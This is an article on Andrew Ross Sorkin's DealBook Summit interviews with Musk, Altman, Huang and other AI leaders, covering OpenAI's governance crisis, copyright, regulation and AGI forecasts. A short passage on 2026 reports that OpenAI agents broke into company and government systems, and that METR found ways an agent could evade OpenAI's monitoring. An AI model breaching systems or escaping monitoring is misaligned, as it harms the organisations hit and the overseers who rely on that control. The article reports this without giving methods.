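# Andrew Ross Sorkin's DealBook interviews with AI leaders on risk

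## Andrew Ross Sorkin and how the DealBook interviews work

Andrew Ross Sorkin is an American financial journalist who founded DealBook, the financial news service of The New York Times, and co-anchors Squawk Box, CNBC's weekday morning business programme. He hosts the annual DealBook Summit, a New York conference where he interviews executives and politicians in front of an audience. Artificial intelligence has been a major topic there since 2023. Sorkin has questioned Elon Musk about it, as well as the heads of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI (the company behind ChatGPT), and Jensen Huang, who ran the chip maker Nvidia until November 2026. He has asked them whether the technology is safe, who controls it, how soon it will match human abilities, and what happens if the money invested in it is never recovered.

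The terms artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence recur in these conversations. AGI is AI that matches people across most intellectual work, and superintelligence is AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work. Speakers set the threshold for AGI differently, so a forecast of its arrival means little unless the speaker says what would count.

### A reporter of deals

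Sorkin began at the Times in 1995 as an 18-year-old intern and had published 71 articles there before he finished college. He joined full-time in 1999 to cover European mergers from London and became the paper's chief mergers and acquisitions reporter a year later. *Andrew Ross Sorkin*, the Milken Institute's speaker biography, still lists that title alongside his editing posts. He broke the news of Chase's purchase of J.P. Morgan and of Hewlett-Packard's purchase of Compaq. A merger reporter depends on staying on speaking terms with the few bankers, lawyers and executives who know about a deal before it becomes public, because they can choose which reporter to tell.

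Sorkin started DealBook in October 2001 as a daily email newsletter. *Sorkin looks back at DealBook's founding as it turns 25* (Roush, 2026) excerpts his anniversary note at length. In it, Sorkin recalls that about a week after the launch, the assistant to the chief executive of a very large company called to ask whether DealBook could arrive by fax every morning. He writes that the newsletter, though it looked like a publication about deals, was always about money and "really about power and the people behind that power". After the 2008 financial crisis, its readership spread to Congress, the White House and the regulators.

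His book on that crisis, *Too Big to Fail* (2009), reconstructs the bank rescues largely from the accounts of the people who negotiated them. He became a co-anchor of CNBC's *Squawk Box* in July 2011. In October 2025 he published *1929*, a history of the Wall Street crash, and the book has influenced his questions about AI spending since.

### From invitation to headline

The guests come from both business and politics. In 2023 they included Vice President Kamala Harris, Disney's chief executive Bob Iger and Lina Khan, then head of the Federal Trade Commission. The New York Times' *5 Takeaways From the 2025 DealBook Summit* (2025) put AI among the day's main subjects, along with tariffs, cryptocurrency and President Trump's economic policy. The paper promotes the event by emphasizing the rank of its speakers, and its *Dario Amodei, Scott Bessent, Erika Kirk Among Speakers at DealBook Summit*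 (2025) promised interviews with some of the most powerful people in finance, technology and government.

| Summit | AI leaders on stage |
|---|---|
| 29 November 2023 | Elon Musk (Tesla, SpaceX and the AI company xAI); Jensen Huang (Nvidia) |
| 4 December 2024 | Sam Altman (OpenAI); Sundar Pichai (Google); Jeff Bezos (founder of Amazon) |
| 3 December 2025 | Dario Amodei (Anthropic, maker of the Claude models); Alex Karp (Palantir, a data and AI contractor) |
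| 18 November 2026 | Sam Altman and Greg Brockman (OpenAI's chief executive and president, together) |

Guests get attention from the interviews, and several have appeared in a week when they had a use for it. Musk, at least, received no speaking fee. He sat down with Sorkin the evening before Tesla's first Cybertruck deliveries and told the room it would be the year's biggest product launch anywhere. Keegan reports in *Sam Altman denies OpenAI’s Microsoft deal is falling apart, teases product launches* that Altman used part of his session at the 2024 Summit to preview a series of announcements that OpenAI called its "12 Days". Altman's 2026 appearance was the day before Anthropic, his closest rival, was due to start trading on the stock market.

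The Times sells tickets and sponsorships, so people in the business audience are often colleagues, customers or competitors of the person on stage, and Sorkin makes use of that. During the Musk interview, he brought up his conversation with Iger earlier that day and pointed out that the executive responsible for selling X's advertising was in the room. Most sessions last around half an hour, but Musk's, which closed the 2023 programme, ran for about an hour and a half.

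The interviews happen live, so a guest cannot take back an answer and no press officer can trim one. But Sorkin also has no time to check a figure before moving on, and the claim goes out with the rest of the recording. The Times publishes the sessions as video and audio. The New York Times' *Inside This Year's Dealbook Summit* (2025) announced that podcast listeners could hear the 2025 conversations from 4 December, the day after the event.

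Most people encounter the interviews in a third form, as news stories about a single remark. Two outlets had reported on the OpenAI session before noon in New York on 18 November 2026. *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe* (Katz, 2026) led with Altman's doubts about a competitor. *‘Hard to imagine the AI industry without Jensen’* (Constantin, 2026) led with Altman's praise for Huang, who had resigned from Nvidia six days earlier. Someone who read only the second story would have thought the session was about personalities and share prices.

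### The opening of the Musk interview

The opening minutes of Sorkin's November 2023 interview with Musk show unusually openly the terms on which such conversations take place. Musk had recently endorsed an antisemitic post on X, the social network he owns, as "the actual truth". Advertisers were leaving and the White House had condemned him. Rev's transcript, *DealBook Summit 2023 Elon Musk Interview* (2023), shows that Sorkin still began with praise, introducing Musk as the richest person in the world, perhaps the most consequential, and the head of its most innovative companies. Sorkin recalled that after they met 16 years earlier, he went back to his newsroom and said, "I think I just met the next Steve Jobs." He added that he would stand by that.

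Sorkin then told Musk that many people had called to object to the booking, asking, "Should you platform him?" Musk replied, "I have a platform." Sorkin answered the objection by saying that a journalist's role is to hold conversations, "to inquire and sometimes even interrogate ideas".

Musk told Sorkin, whom he had just called Jonathan, "The only reason I'm here is because you are a friend." He asked what his speaking fee was, and Sorkin confirmed that there was none. Sorkin seemed uneasy with the word "friend" and said that whatever friendship they had was not great and that they did not talk much. Musk nevertheless repeated that he was there only because he had promised to come.

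Musk gave his time and Sorkin gave him a warm introduction and a long hearing, but the public also got a lot from the interview. Sorkin raised Musk's post right away and stayed on it. He said that people were calling Musk an antisemite, and that as an American Jew he had been most disturbed to see real antisemites cheering. Musk conceded that he had handed "a loaded gun" to people who hated him, apologized, and later called the post perhaps the "worst and dumbest" he had ever written. When Sorkin turned to the advertisers, Musk twice told them to go fuck themselves. Sorkin responded that the advertisers would say Musk had killed the company himself.

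That interview was hardly soft, but its weakness is that Sorkin often asks how a guest feels about something when he could ask whether it is true. When Musk claimed to have done more for the environment than any other human being, Sorkin's next question was "How do you feel about that?" Musk also explained his post by saying that prominent Jewish donors had funded groups that supported Hamas. Sorkin didn't ask for names or evidence, and moved on to the headlines and the economic damage. This style draws out a guest's state of mind very well. It is less suited to testing factual claims that the guest has an interest in making, which include most of what an AI executive says about the safety of an unreleased model.

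Sorkin also tends to attribute his hardest points to other people. He told Musk that people say he is an antisemite, that advertisers would say he killed the company, and that some people think he should never have bought X. This keeps the conversation going, because the guest can be angry at the absent critic and stay civil with Sorkin. It also lets the guest talk about the critic's motives instead of answering the criticism.

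### The charge of access journalism

Access journalism is reporting that depends on the cooperation of powerful people and may be softened to keep it. Critics first accused Sorkin of it over his coverage of Wall Street, before he became interested in AI.

In October 2011 Sorkin wrote a column about Occupy Wall Street, the protest camp in lower Manhattan, and said he had visited it after the chief executive of a major bank rang to ask if it was a big deal. Glenn Greenwald, then a columnist at Salon, criticised this the same month, arguing that a banker had acted as the reporter's assignment editor. In 2013, after Edward Snowden leaked American surveillance documents, Sorkin said on television that he would arrest Snowden and would "almost arrest" Greenwald, who had published the material. Sorkin apologised the next day and Greenwald accepted.

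Sorkin's columns, however, provide some evidence that access did not stop him from writing against the interests of the people he relied on for news. In 2007 he was among the first journalists to attack the tax treatment of "carried interest", the share of profits that private equity and hedge fund managers receive, calling it a charade. In 2014 he criticized American companies that merged with smaller foreign firms to cut their tax bills, and described the banks advising them as "corporate co-conspirators". Both examples concern tax, where the facts were public and he needed nobody's permission to use them.

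The most controversial Summit interview was with Sam Bankman-Fried, on 30 November 2022. His cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, had gone bankrupt less than three weeks before, and customers could not withdraw billions of dollars in deposits. He appeared by video from the Bahamas. Sorkin read him a letter from a customer who accused Bankman-Fried of stealing his life savings. Bankman-Fried said that he had never tried to commit fraud. The hedge fund manager Bill Ackman wrote on Twitter the same day that he thought Bankman-Fried was telling the truth. Police in the Bahamas arrested Bankman-Fried in December, and a New York jury convicted him of fraud within a year of the interview.

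*New york times dealbook summit elon musk bob iger david zaslav* (Kastrenakes and Sato, 2023), a live report on the following year's event, called the interview "disastrous" without saying for whom. It was arguably bad for Bankman-Fried, who went against the usual advice of defence lawyers and put his account on the record while investigators were still at work. But it also gave him a prestigious stage on which to play the careless manager, and at least one experienced investor believed him. The customer's letter contained the hostile question, but a live conversation could not supply the company's books, and without those viewers had little to go on except Bankman-Fried's manner.

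Sorkin's most direct answer on such bookings is his 2023 reply to the callers. It persuasively defends holding the interview at all, since Musk hardly needed the Times to be heard and would not have faced those questions on his own network. But the charge about access mostly concerns the questions an interviewer leaves out so that the guest will come back. Sorkin's anniversary note of October 2026, which is not addressed to any critic, comes a little closer to answering that charge. In the passage that Roush reproduced, he says DealBook tries to report "without taking sides" and "with empathy", and that when it holds someone accountable "the goal isn't simply to assign blame" but to understand what happened. A critic of access would probably focus on the word "empathy", because it describes how Sorkin got Musk to apologise and also explains why he left Musk's larger boasts unchallenged.

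None of these complaints concerns the way he questions people about AI. The closest concerns the 2026 Summit and comes from the opposite political side. Sorkin asked Palmer Luckey, founder of the autonomous-weapons company Anduril, a question from Wes Bryant, a retired master sergeant, about defence contractors buying influence at the Pentagon. Luckey answered that nobody would have asked this of Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, when he sat on the Defense Innovation Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, under President Biden. Schmidt in fact chaired that board from 2016 to 2020, under Presidents Obama and Trump. Townhall's *NYT Columnist Thought He Had a Tough Question for This Military Tech* (2026), a conservative column, repeated the mistake and presented the reply as a decisive defeat for Sorkin.

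Sorkin had a conflict of interest when he interviewed Altman in December 2024. His employer, The New York Times, had sued OpenAI for copyright infringement a year earlier, and the case was still ongoing.

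## Questions about who controls AI and whether it is safe

OpenAI was also a subject at the 2023 Summit, because the company had just spent two weeks in a public fight over who ran it. On 17 November its board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors but giving no example. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a director, told him on a video call, which Altman took in a Las Vegas hotel before a Formula 1 race. Karen Hao describes the call in her book about the company, which the Chinese business magazine 中国企业家杂志 summarises in *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026). Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, had complained to the board about Altman's management, yet she was the first to sign the staff letter demanding his return. Sutskever signed it as well. The directors gave in after four days, and most of them left. Metz (2023) reported that Altman's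 reinstatement became official on 29 November, the day of the Summit.

The OpenAI board crisis raised an unusual question for a business audience: why did the investors have no say? OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it created a subsidiary that could take investors' money and pay them a limited return, but the nonprofit's board stayed in charge of both. *How OpenAI’s unusual governance structure backfired* (Mathews, 2023) reports that the design was meant to limit any one company's control over AGI. Microsoft had invested about $13 billion and held roughly 49% of the subsidiary. *OpenAI’s ‘unusual’ board could fire CEO Sam Altman without asking permission* (Confino, 2023) explains that the directors still did not need Microsoft's consent to remove the chief executive.

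OpenAI's directors needed the staff to stay, but Microsoft offered all of them jobs, and they had a financial reason to want Altman back. Fortune (2023) reported that employees had been about to sell shares at a price that valued the company at $86 billion, a sale that seemed to be off without him. Beltran (2023) reported that some venture capital firms considered suing the board. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that "surprises are bad" and that the governance had to change. *After being blindsided by Sam Altman firing, Satya Nadella vows OpenAI governance* (Jones, 2023) noted that he left open whether he wanted a board seat. Microsoft ended up with a non-voting observer on the board. *OpenAI’s ongoing uncertainty is a gift to the company’s rivals* (Meyer, 2023) predicted that the other investors would not get seats either. The nonprofit kept its legal authority, but the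 episode showed that its directors could not dismiss Altman and keep the company together.

### Musk on OpenAI and its "ring of power"

About 45 minutes into his interview with Musk that evening, Sorkin turned to AI and asked what Musk, as a co-founder of OpenAI, thought of the previous two weeks. According to Rev's transcript, Musk said he had wanted OpenAI to be a counterweight to Google, which he said then employed two-thirds of the world's AI talent. He had argued about AI safety late into the night with Google's co-founder Larry Page and concluded that Page did not care about it, especially after Page called him a "speciesist" for favouring humans. OpenAI was supposed to publish its work openly, but Musk said it should now be called "super closed source for maximum profit AI". He also asked whether a nonprofit could legally become a $90 billion business.

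Sorkin did not challenge this account and moved on to Sutskever. He could have pointed out that the nonprofit still controlled the business, since its board had used that control twelve days earlier. In March 2024 OpenAI published a 2016 email exchange in which Sutskever told Musk that the company would become less open as its technology advanced, and that it was fine not to share the science. Musk answered "Yup". OpenAI also said that during talks in 2017 about a for-profit company, Musk had wanted to be its majority owner and chief executive. OpenAI was defending a lawsuit and chose which emails to release, but the exchange with Sutskever weakens Musk's account of a promise that other people broke.

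In the most widely repeated part of the conversation, Musk discussed Sutskever's attempt to fire Altman. Musk had recruited Sutskever to OpenAI, which he said had ended his friendship with Page. He praised Sutskever's "strong moral compass" and said the world should know why such a person had wanted to fire Altman. If the reason was not serious, he said, the board should resign. He said he had asked many people and found nobody who knew the reason. When Sorkin asked what he thought of Altman, Musk replied, "The ring of power can corrupt, and he has the ring of power." He added that he was worried about "some dangerous element of AI that they've created".

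Sorkin suggested the word "discovered" instead, and Musk said yes. When Sorkin asked whether he thought OpenAI had discovered something, Musk said, "That'd be my guess."

Musk had raised the danger himself, but Sorkin recast it as a discovery, which suggests a secret breakthrough rather than a risky product created in the ordinary course of business. A week earlier, Tong, Dastin and Hu (2023) had reported for Reuters that OpenAI researchers wrote to the board about a powerful AI discovery before Altman's dismissal. Reuters had not seen the letter, and The Verge quoted a source who said the board never received one. Sorkin mentioned neither report. He also left out an internal memo of 18 November, quoted in Popular Science's *Actually, never mind, Sam Altman is back as OpenAI’s CEO*, in which OpenAI's chief operating officer told staff that the decision had nothing to do with the company's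 safety practices. Instead he asked how Musk's own AI company compared with its rivals. This left Musk on record with a theory that Sorkin had helped to word, although Musk had just admitted that he did not know why Altman was dismissed.

### What the dismissal was about

Later evidence contradicts the theory. OpenAI hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate the dismissal and published a summary of the firm's findings in March 2024. WilmerHale concluded that the cause was a breakdown of trust between Altman and the board, not concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. It also found that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. OpenAI never released the full report, so outsiders have only the company's summary of an inquiry into its own chief executive.

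People who voted against Altman have given a much harsher account, but they agree that trust was the issue. *OpenAI: Leaks Confirm the Story* quotes reporting by the Times that the directors thought Altman was withholding information about his plans for a chip venture in the Middle East, and that Sutskever believed Altman was disparaging the board to executives. Helen Toner, one of the directors, said in May 2024 that the board had learned about ChatGPT's release from Twitter. She also said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes.

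Sutskever testified in October 2025. His 52-page memo to the independent directors had accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against each other. He said he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, and that most of the screenshots in the memo came from Murati. Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *OpenAI: The Board Expands* that she had strongly denied early reports that she was a main source for the board. A year of deliberation does not fit a sudden reaction to a laboratory discovery. The directors' concern about safety was mainly that they could not oversee it if they could not believe what Altman told them.

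Doubts about Altman's honesty have persisted. In April 2026 The New Yorker published an investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, who had obtained hundreds of pages of notes Amodei made while at OpenAI about his dealings with Altman. Fortune (2026) said it was hard to finish the article believing that Altman could be trusted, but added that many of its facts were already known.

Sutskever gave that testimony in a case Musk brought. Three months after asking on Sorkin's stage whether OpenAI's transformation was legal, Musk sued the company for abandoning its founding purpose. He withdrew the first suit in June 2024 and filed another in federal court that August. In *The Great Reset At OpenAI*, an episode of the podcast Core Memory, Altman said he was worried that Musk would drop the case before it reached a courtroom. Musk did not, and by early May 2026 Fortune had run a photograph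 of Altman and Brockman in the courthouse. While the suit was pending, in October 2025, OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose. The nonprofit took about 26% of the shares and the right to appoint the board, and Microsoft took about 27%.

### Altman on Musk's political power

When Sorkin interviewed Altman in December 2024, Donald Trump had won the presidential election and chosen Musk to help lead a drive to cut government spending and regulation. Musk's company xAI competed with OpenAI, and Musk had asked a judge to block OpenAI's restructuring. This raised the worry that he would use his influence in government against OpenAI.

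Altman said he was "not that worried" that Musk would use political power to hurt competitors. According to the Associated Press' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says it would be ‘profoundly un-American’* (2024), he said that doing so would be profoundly un-American, that people would not tolerate it, and that he did not think Musk would do it, though he acknowledged he might be wrong. He called the end of his friendship with Musk "tremendously sad" but attributed the lawsuit to competition.

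It is hard to know how much of this Altman believed. His company needed federal goodwill, so he had every reason to compliment the president-elect's adviser in public, and the remark also set a standard that others could later hold Musk to. In May 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that Musk had tried to stop OpenAI's data-centre project in the United Arab Emirates, telling officials at an Emirati firm that Trump would not approve it unless xAI was included. The administration backed the project anyway. By that account, Altman misjudged what Musk would attempt but was right that it would not work.

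Sorkin also raised OpenAI's dependence on Microsoft, citing reports that their partnership was breaking up. Altman denied this, but Keegan reported that he conceded there were "misalignments or challenges", admitting more than he did about Musk.

### Copyright and the Times's lawsuit

Sorkin's employer, The New York Times, already had a stake in the copyright questions he asked in 2023. He told Musk that he cared about copyright as somebody in the "journalistic business", but did not say that his newspaper had been negotiating with OpenAI since April over the use of its articles. The Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft on 27 December 2023, four weeks after the Musk interview.

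Sorkin's premise was that AI companies did not admit to training their models on copyrighted work. Musk called any such denial "a lie" and said all the models were "obviously" trained on it. He was right about the training, but OpenAI had not denied it. In a 2019 submission to the US Patent and Trademark Office, the company acknowledged that training data included copyrighted works and argued that this was fair use, the American legal doctrine that allows some copying without permission. Sorkin's question about whether the companies were lying drew a memorable accusation but missed the real dispute, which was whether the fair use argument was correct.

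Sorkin did better when he asked about Musk's own business. Users of X constantly post passages from newspaper articles. Each quotation may be fair use, but Sorkin pointed out that together the posts could contain a whole article, which xAI could use for training. He asked how the original owners should feel about that. Musk said he didn't know, and that by the time the courts had decided such cases "we'll have digital God". Sorkin asked whether that was good or bad, which let Musk drop the subject of ownership and talk about living in interesting times. Musk had accused his competitors of concealment, but in December 2025 xAI sued California to block a law requiring AI developers to publish summaries of their training data.

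The conflict of interest was public by the time of the Altman interview. Lawyers for the Times and OpenAI had argued about evidence before a magistrate judge for more than four hours the previous day. Altman compared training to reading, saying that an AI that reads a physics textbook can learn physics and use it elsewhere, as a person can. The comparison leaves out the Times's complaint that ChatGPT could reproduce its articles almost word for word. Altman then said that he did not like to be rude as a guest in someone else's house, but that the Times was "on the wrong side of history in many ways".

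Sorkin replied, to laughter, that "we" could debate it and would do so in court, using a pronoun that put him on the plaintiff's side. He frankly acknowledged the conflict with this joke, but he also closed the topic just when an independent interviewer would have asked about the copied articles. He had no good option, since pressing Altman would have looked like advocacy for his employer. A colleague from another news organisation could have taken over for those few minutes, although many publishers also have a stake. The Associated Press, for example, disclosed at the foot of its report that it licenses part of its archive to OpenAI.

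In April 2025 the judge, Sidney Stein, allowed most of the Times's claims to proceed. The courts have since combined the case with similar ones from authors and other publishers, and the combined cases were still pending in November 2026, according to *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation* (Authors Alliance, November 2026). Musk's prediction that the law would be slow has held up well.

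### Nuclear bombs and regulation

Musk told Sorkin that he used to lose sleep over the danger of AI. He had become fatalistic and decided that he would want to be alive to see it even if annihilation were certain. He also claimed to be the biggest single reason governments were starting to regulate AI. He said that AI was "more dangerous than nuclear bombs" and that people are not allowed to build nuclear bombs in their backyards.

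The comparison supports some oversight but gives little idea of what kind. Governments limit nuclear weapons largely by controlling uranium and plutonium, which are scarce and which inspectors can measure. A few minutes earlier, Musk had described an AI model as a file of numbers, and anyone who obtains such a file can copy it. Sorkin did not ask what a regulator should inspect, or whether Musk was more afraid of people misusing AI or of losing control of it.

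Sorkin asked Musk why he wanted regulators involved in AI, now that he owned an AI company, when he had fought them for years at Tesla and elsewhere. This was among the better challenges of the evening because it implied that rules might suit Musk commercially. Musk answered that his companies complied with perhaps 100 million regulations and ignored about five, and only when a rule failed to serve the public. Sorkin then asked whether that meant Musk decided for himself which laws counted. "You're fundamentally mistaken," Musk said, and told him that the rules a carmaker has to follow would fill a room.

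Sorkin moved on to TikTok without naming a case, although the Securities and Exchange Commission had gone to court in October 2023 to make Musk testify about his purchases of Twitter shares. Musk's later conduct on AI partly supports him. In August 2024 he endorsed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest models, including his company xAI, to take safety measures. OpenAI opposed the bill, and the governor vetoed it.

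### OpenAI's answers in 2026

Altman returned to the Summit with Brockman in November 2026. Over the preceding year, OpenAI's own systems had done some of the things that critics had warned about. Its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves, had broken into the systems of several companies, including the AI platform Hugging Face, and into government systems, including an Australian Medicare data portal. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, November 2026) reported that the Medicare breach happened in June and that the government did not hear of it until September.

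Altman described the incidents as lessons. 凤凰网's *奥特曼称AI安全与发展难两全* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Times's report, quotes him as saying that safety and progress involve trade-offs and that OpenAI cannot please everyone. He defended "iterative deployment", the policy of releasing systems in stages and learning from what happens, arguing that contact with reality is the only known way to make the technology safe. This is a reasonable argument for testing a product on customers who have agreed to use it, but the Australian government had not agreed to anything. A policy of learning from accidents also depends on telling the victims promptly.

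Brockman said that models had become capable enough to force the whole industry to think about safety, which he called a huge cultural change. OpenAI had announced two days earlier that independent researchers, including some from the evaluation groups METR and Apollo Research, would assess its models. METR had already reported several ways an agent could escape the company's monitoring (*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, October 2026), and OpenAI has since extended that monitoring.

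The interviewer also asked Altman about safety at Anthropic. "I don't know, and I think they also don't really know what we're doing," he answered, according to Katz's report. He said that a race "in the fog of war" was bad and that more caution was needed now. Katz's headline included only the first half of the answer, but Altman was saying that neither company could see enough of the other's work.

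Altman was speaking as a rival, and securities rules discourage a company that is about to list its shares from responding in public. He also had more information than "I don't know" suggests, because OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's released models for dangerous behaviour in the summer of 2025 and published the results. Those tests could not cover unreleased systems or internal practices, which may be what Altman meant. Sorkin could usefully have asked what information Altman wanted from Anthropic and whether OpenAI would provide the same.

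Altman's call for caution is also in tension with what he had said six weeks earlier. *OpenAI's Sam Altman says AI benefits justify accepting some risks* (Revell, 2026) reports that in October he resisted Anthropic's appeal for slower development and argued that the benefits of AI justified some misuse, scams and hacking. *Sam Altman says the world has to accept the ‘bad things’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that he made an exception for catastrophic risks. The two positions are compatible if "more caution" applies only to catastrophes, but Altman gave no threshold at which OpenAI would delay a model.

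Sorkin's interview the same day with Anduril's Palmer Luckey dealt with AI mainly as a tool for breaking into computers. Failures at Apple, Microsoft and two federal agencies had led to talk of a cyberattack, which officials denied. Technopolis News' *Palmer Luckey doesn't deny he's a doomsday prepper* (2026) reports that Sorkin pressed Luckey about remarks he had made backstage on a possible cyber war. Luckey hinted that the public would soon learn more. He said AI was helping attackers write programs that exploit software flaws, while old systems took too long to update. According to 东方财富网's *Anduril 创始人拉奇谈 AI 网络安全* (2026), he expected the advantage to go in the long run to whoever used AI well for defence. He sells technology to the military, so he had a commercial interest in that conclusion. Luckey made headlines by replying, when asked if he was preparing for disaster, that he owned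 an underground missile base.

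## Questions about how soon AI will match people

Sorkin has also asked his guests how soon AI will match people, and some of the dates they gave have now arrived. In 2023 and 2024, five executives told him how far or how fast they expected the technology to advance. Their answers are hard to compare because each had a different idea of what would count as matching people.

| Speaker | Forecast | When to judge it | State in early December 2026 |
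|---|---|---|---|
| Jensen Huang, November 2023 | Software that does about as well as a normal person on many tests of basic intelligence | November 2028 | Already true of most written tests |
| Elon Musk, November 2023 | AI that can write a novel as good as J.K. Rowling's, discover new physics or invent new technology | 29 November 2026 | True if one of the three is enough, unproven if AI must do all three |
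| Sam Altman, December 2024 | AGI sooner than most people think, mattering "much less" | No date given | Depends on the definition, which he left open |
| Sundar Pichai, December 2024 | Harder progress in 2025 | End of 2025 | Perhaps harder, but not visibly slower |
| Jeff Bezos, December 2024 | AI as a layer under everything, like electricity | No date given | Use is spreading fast |

### Huang's tests

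Sorkin interviewed Huang on the same day he interviewed Musk, and asked whether he expected to see AGI in the next ten years. Business Insider reported that Huang said yes, "depending on how you define it". Mammoth Times printed a fuller version of his answer, in which he defined AGI as software that can take "a whole bunch of tests" of basic intelligence and deliver results "fairly competitive to a normal human". Huang expected to see that within five years, which means by late November 2028.

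Huang gave a date and said whom the software had to match, but he didn't name the tests. Eight months earlier, OpenAI had reported that its model GPT-4 passed a simulated bar exam, so on a generous reading his forecast was already true when he made it. He evidently had something harder in mind. Hermiston Herald's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says AGI will be here in 5 years* (2023) quotes him as saying "We can't reason yet". Asked when that would change, he answered, "We'll see." Newsio's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says AI will be ‘fairly competitive’ with humans* (2023) also identified multistep reasoning, where each step depends on the one before, as what AI still lacked. Huang was therefore confident about the five years but had no date for reasoning, which his forecast depended on, and the Herald's headline mentions neither this uncertainty nor the tests.

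AI reasoning advanced quickly. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to work through a problem before answering. In July 2025 experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of research-level mathematics. The best score on that tier in July 2025 had been about 5%, and a normal human would score close to zero. Huang had reason to exaggerate because he sold chips to AI companies, but his forecast was too cautious by at least two years on written tests.

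His definition doesn't cover whether a system that passes the tests can do a job. The research group Epoch AI tried six recent models on tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) found that none of them met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% of the way to that standard, 17 points behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. In research tasks the models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and preferred their own output to better human work. Epoch is one small employer with demanding standards, and two Claude models did match a contractor at analysing a data centre, but test scores alone would still have led an employer to expect better work than the models produced.

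Huang repeated the five-year forecast at Stanford in 2024. He told the audience that "you need to know what the definition of success is", according to SIEPR, the university's economic policy institute.

### Musk's three criteria

Sorkin was more sceptical with Musk that evening. Musk had compared AI to a genie, and Sorkin asked how long it would be before the genie was out of the bottle. Musk said it was "certainly poking its head out". Sorkin then asked about AGI, and reminded Musk that he had "famously" admitted to overstating how quickly things would happen. The reminder was fair, since Musk had told investors in 2019 that Tesla would have a million robotaxis on the road in 2020, and it had none that year.

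Musk asked whether Sorkin meant "smarter than the smartest human at anything," and Sorkin said, "Yep." This was the closest they came to agreeing on a definition. The phrase could mean better than the smartest human at one thing, which a pocket calculator already is, or better at everything, which no machine is.

Musk didn't keep to that phrase. In Rev's transcript, he hesitates over whether AI would outdo people who have computers to help them, which he calls a higher bar. He then says that AI is less than three years from being able to match J.K. Rowling as a novelist, "or discover new physics, or invent new technology". Sorkin next asked about the value of X's data. Sato (2023), who covered the interview live for The Verge, wrote that once again the definition mattered. Her quotation matches the transcript on all three criteria but omits the hesitation.

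The three years ended on 29 November 2026. Musk had joined his criteria with "or", so taken literally he needed only one of them.

Inventing new technology is the easiest criterion to meet. In May 2025 Google DeepMind introduced AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models write programs, test them and improve the best ones. It devised a way of scheduling work in Google's data centres that the company says recovers 0.7% of its computing capacity worldwide. That technology is new and useful, and it arrived well before the deadline. But the criterion is so loose that NASA arguably met it in 2006, when it launched satellites carrying an antenna designed by an evolutionary algorithm.

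Whether AI has made a discovery in physics is harder to judge. On 26 October 2026 OpenAI released a computer-checked AI proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, November 2026) reports that a committee of five outside experts accepted the proof in November. Mathematicians had wanted such a proof for decades, but physicists had been using the theory successfully since the 1970s, and the proof gives them no new particle or force to look for. Someone who thinks of physics as a body of theory could count it as a discovery, though an experimentalist probably wouldn't.

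The evidence is weakest for the novel criterion. For *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked trained writers and ordinary readers to compare short passages by AI and by human experts, without telling them which was which. The trained writers strongly disliked an ordinary chatbot's prose, but they preferred the AI's prose to the experts' once the researchers had trained a model on one author's complete works. The passages were no longer than 450 words, though, and Rowling kept her readers for seven volumes. No AI-written novel has come close to her readership. Sales don't measure quality, but Musk offered no other standard and Sorkin didn't ask for one.

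The most impressive result of the period was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, which the mathematician Levent Alpöge released nine days before the deadline. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026) reports that he found it with Claude, his employer's AI. Alpöge guided the approach until, in his words, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." The proof fits none of the three categories, since it is not a novel, physics or technology. It would count under the phrase Musk had first suggested if "anything" means any one thing, because the best human mathematicians had failed to solve the problem for more than a century and a half.

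Musk's forecast was right as he worded it, but wrong if it meant a machine that could do all of these things. Many listeners probably took it that way, because Sorkin had asked about artificial *general* intelligence. In April 2024 Musk made a stricter forecast, telling Nicolai Tangen, head of Norway's sovereign wealth fund, that AI smarter than the smartest human would probably come the next year, or within two years. The two years ended in April 2026, and Epoch's results from seven months later make the forecast very hard to defend.

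### Altman and the later danger point

A year after Musk's forecast, Sorkin discussed AGI with Altman. Video Highlight's outline of the interview, *The Next Frontier*, places the exchange within a discussion of Microsoft and what would happen to the companies' deal if OpenAI reached AGI. Altman replied that OpenAI meant to treat AGI as a marker along the way. He guessed that it would arrive "sooner than most people in the world think" and "matter much less". Windows Central's *The safety concerns expressed actually don't come at the AGI moment* printed the last part as "it won't matter much less", which reverses the meaning. Other reports of the interview don't have the negative.

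Altman added that many of the safety concerns OpenAI and others had raised "don't come at the AGI moment". He said the world would go on in mostly the same way, with faster growth, and a "long continuation" would lead from AGI to superintelligence. He expected economic disruption to start slowly, because society has a lot of inertia, and then perhaps become intense.

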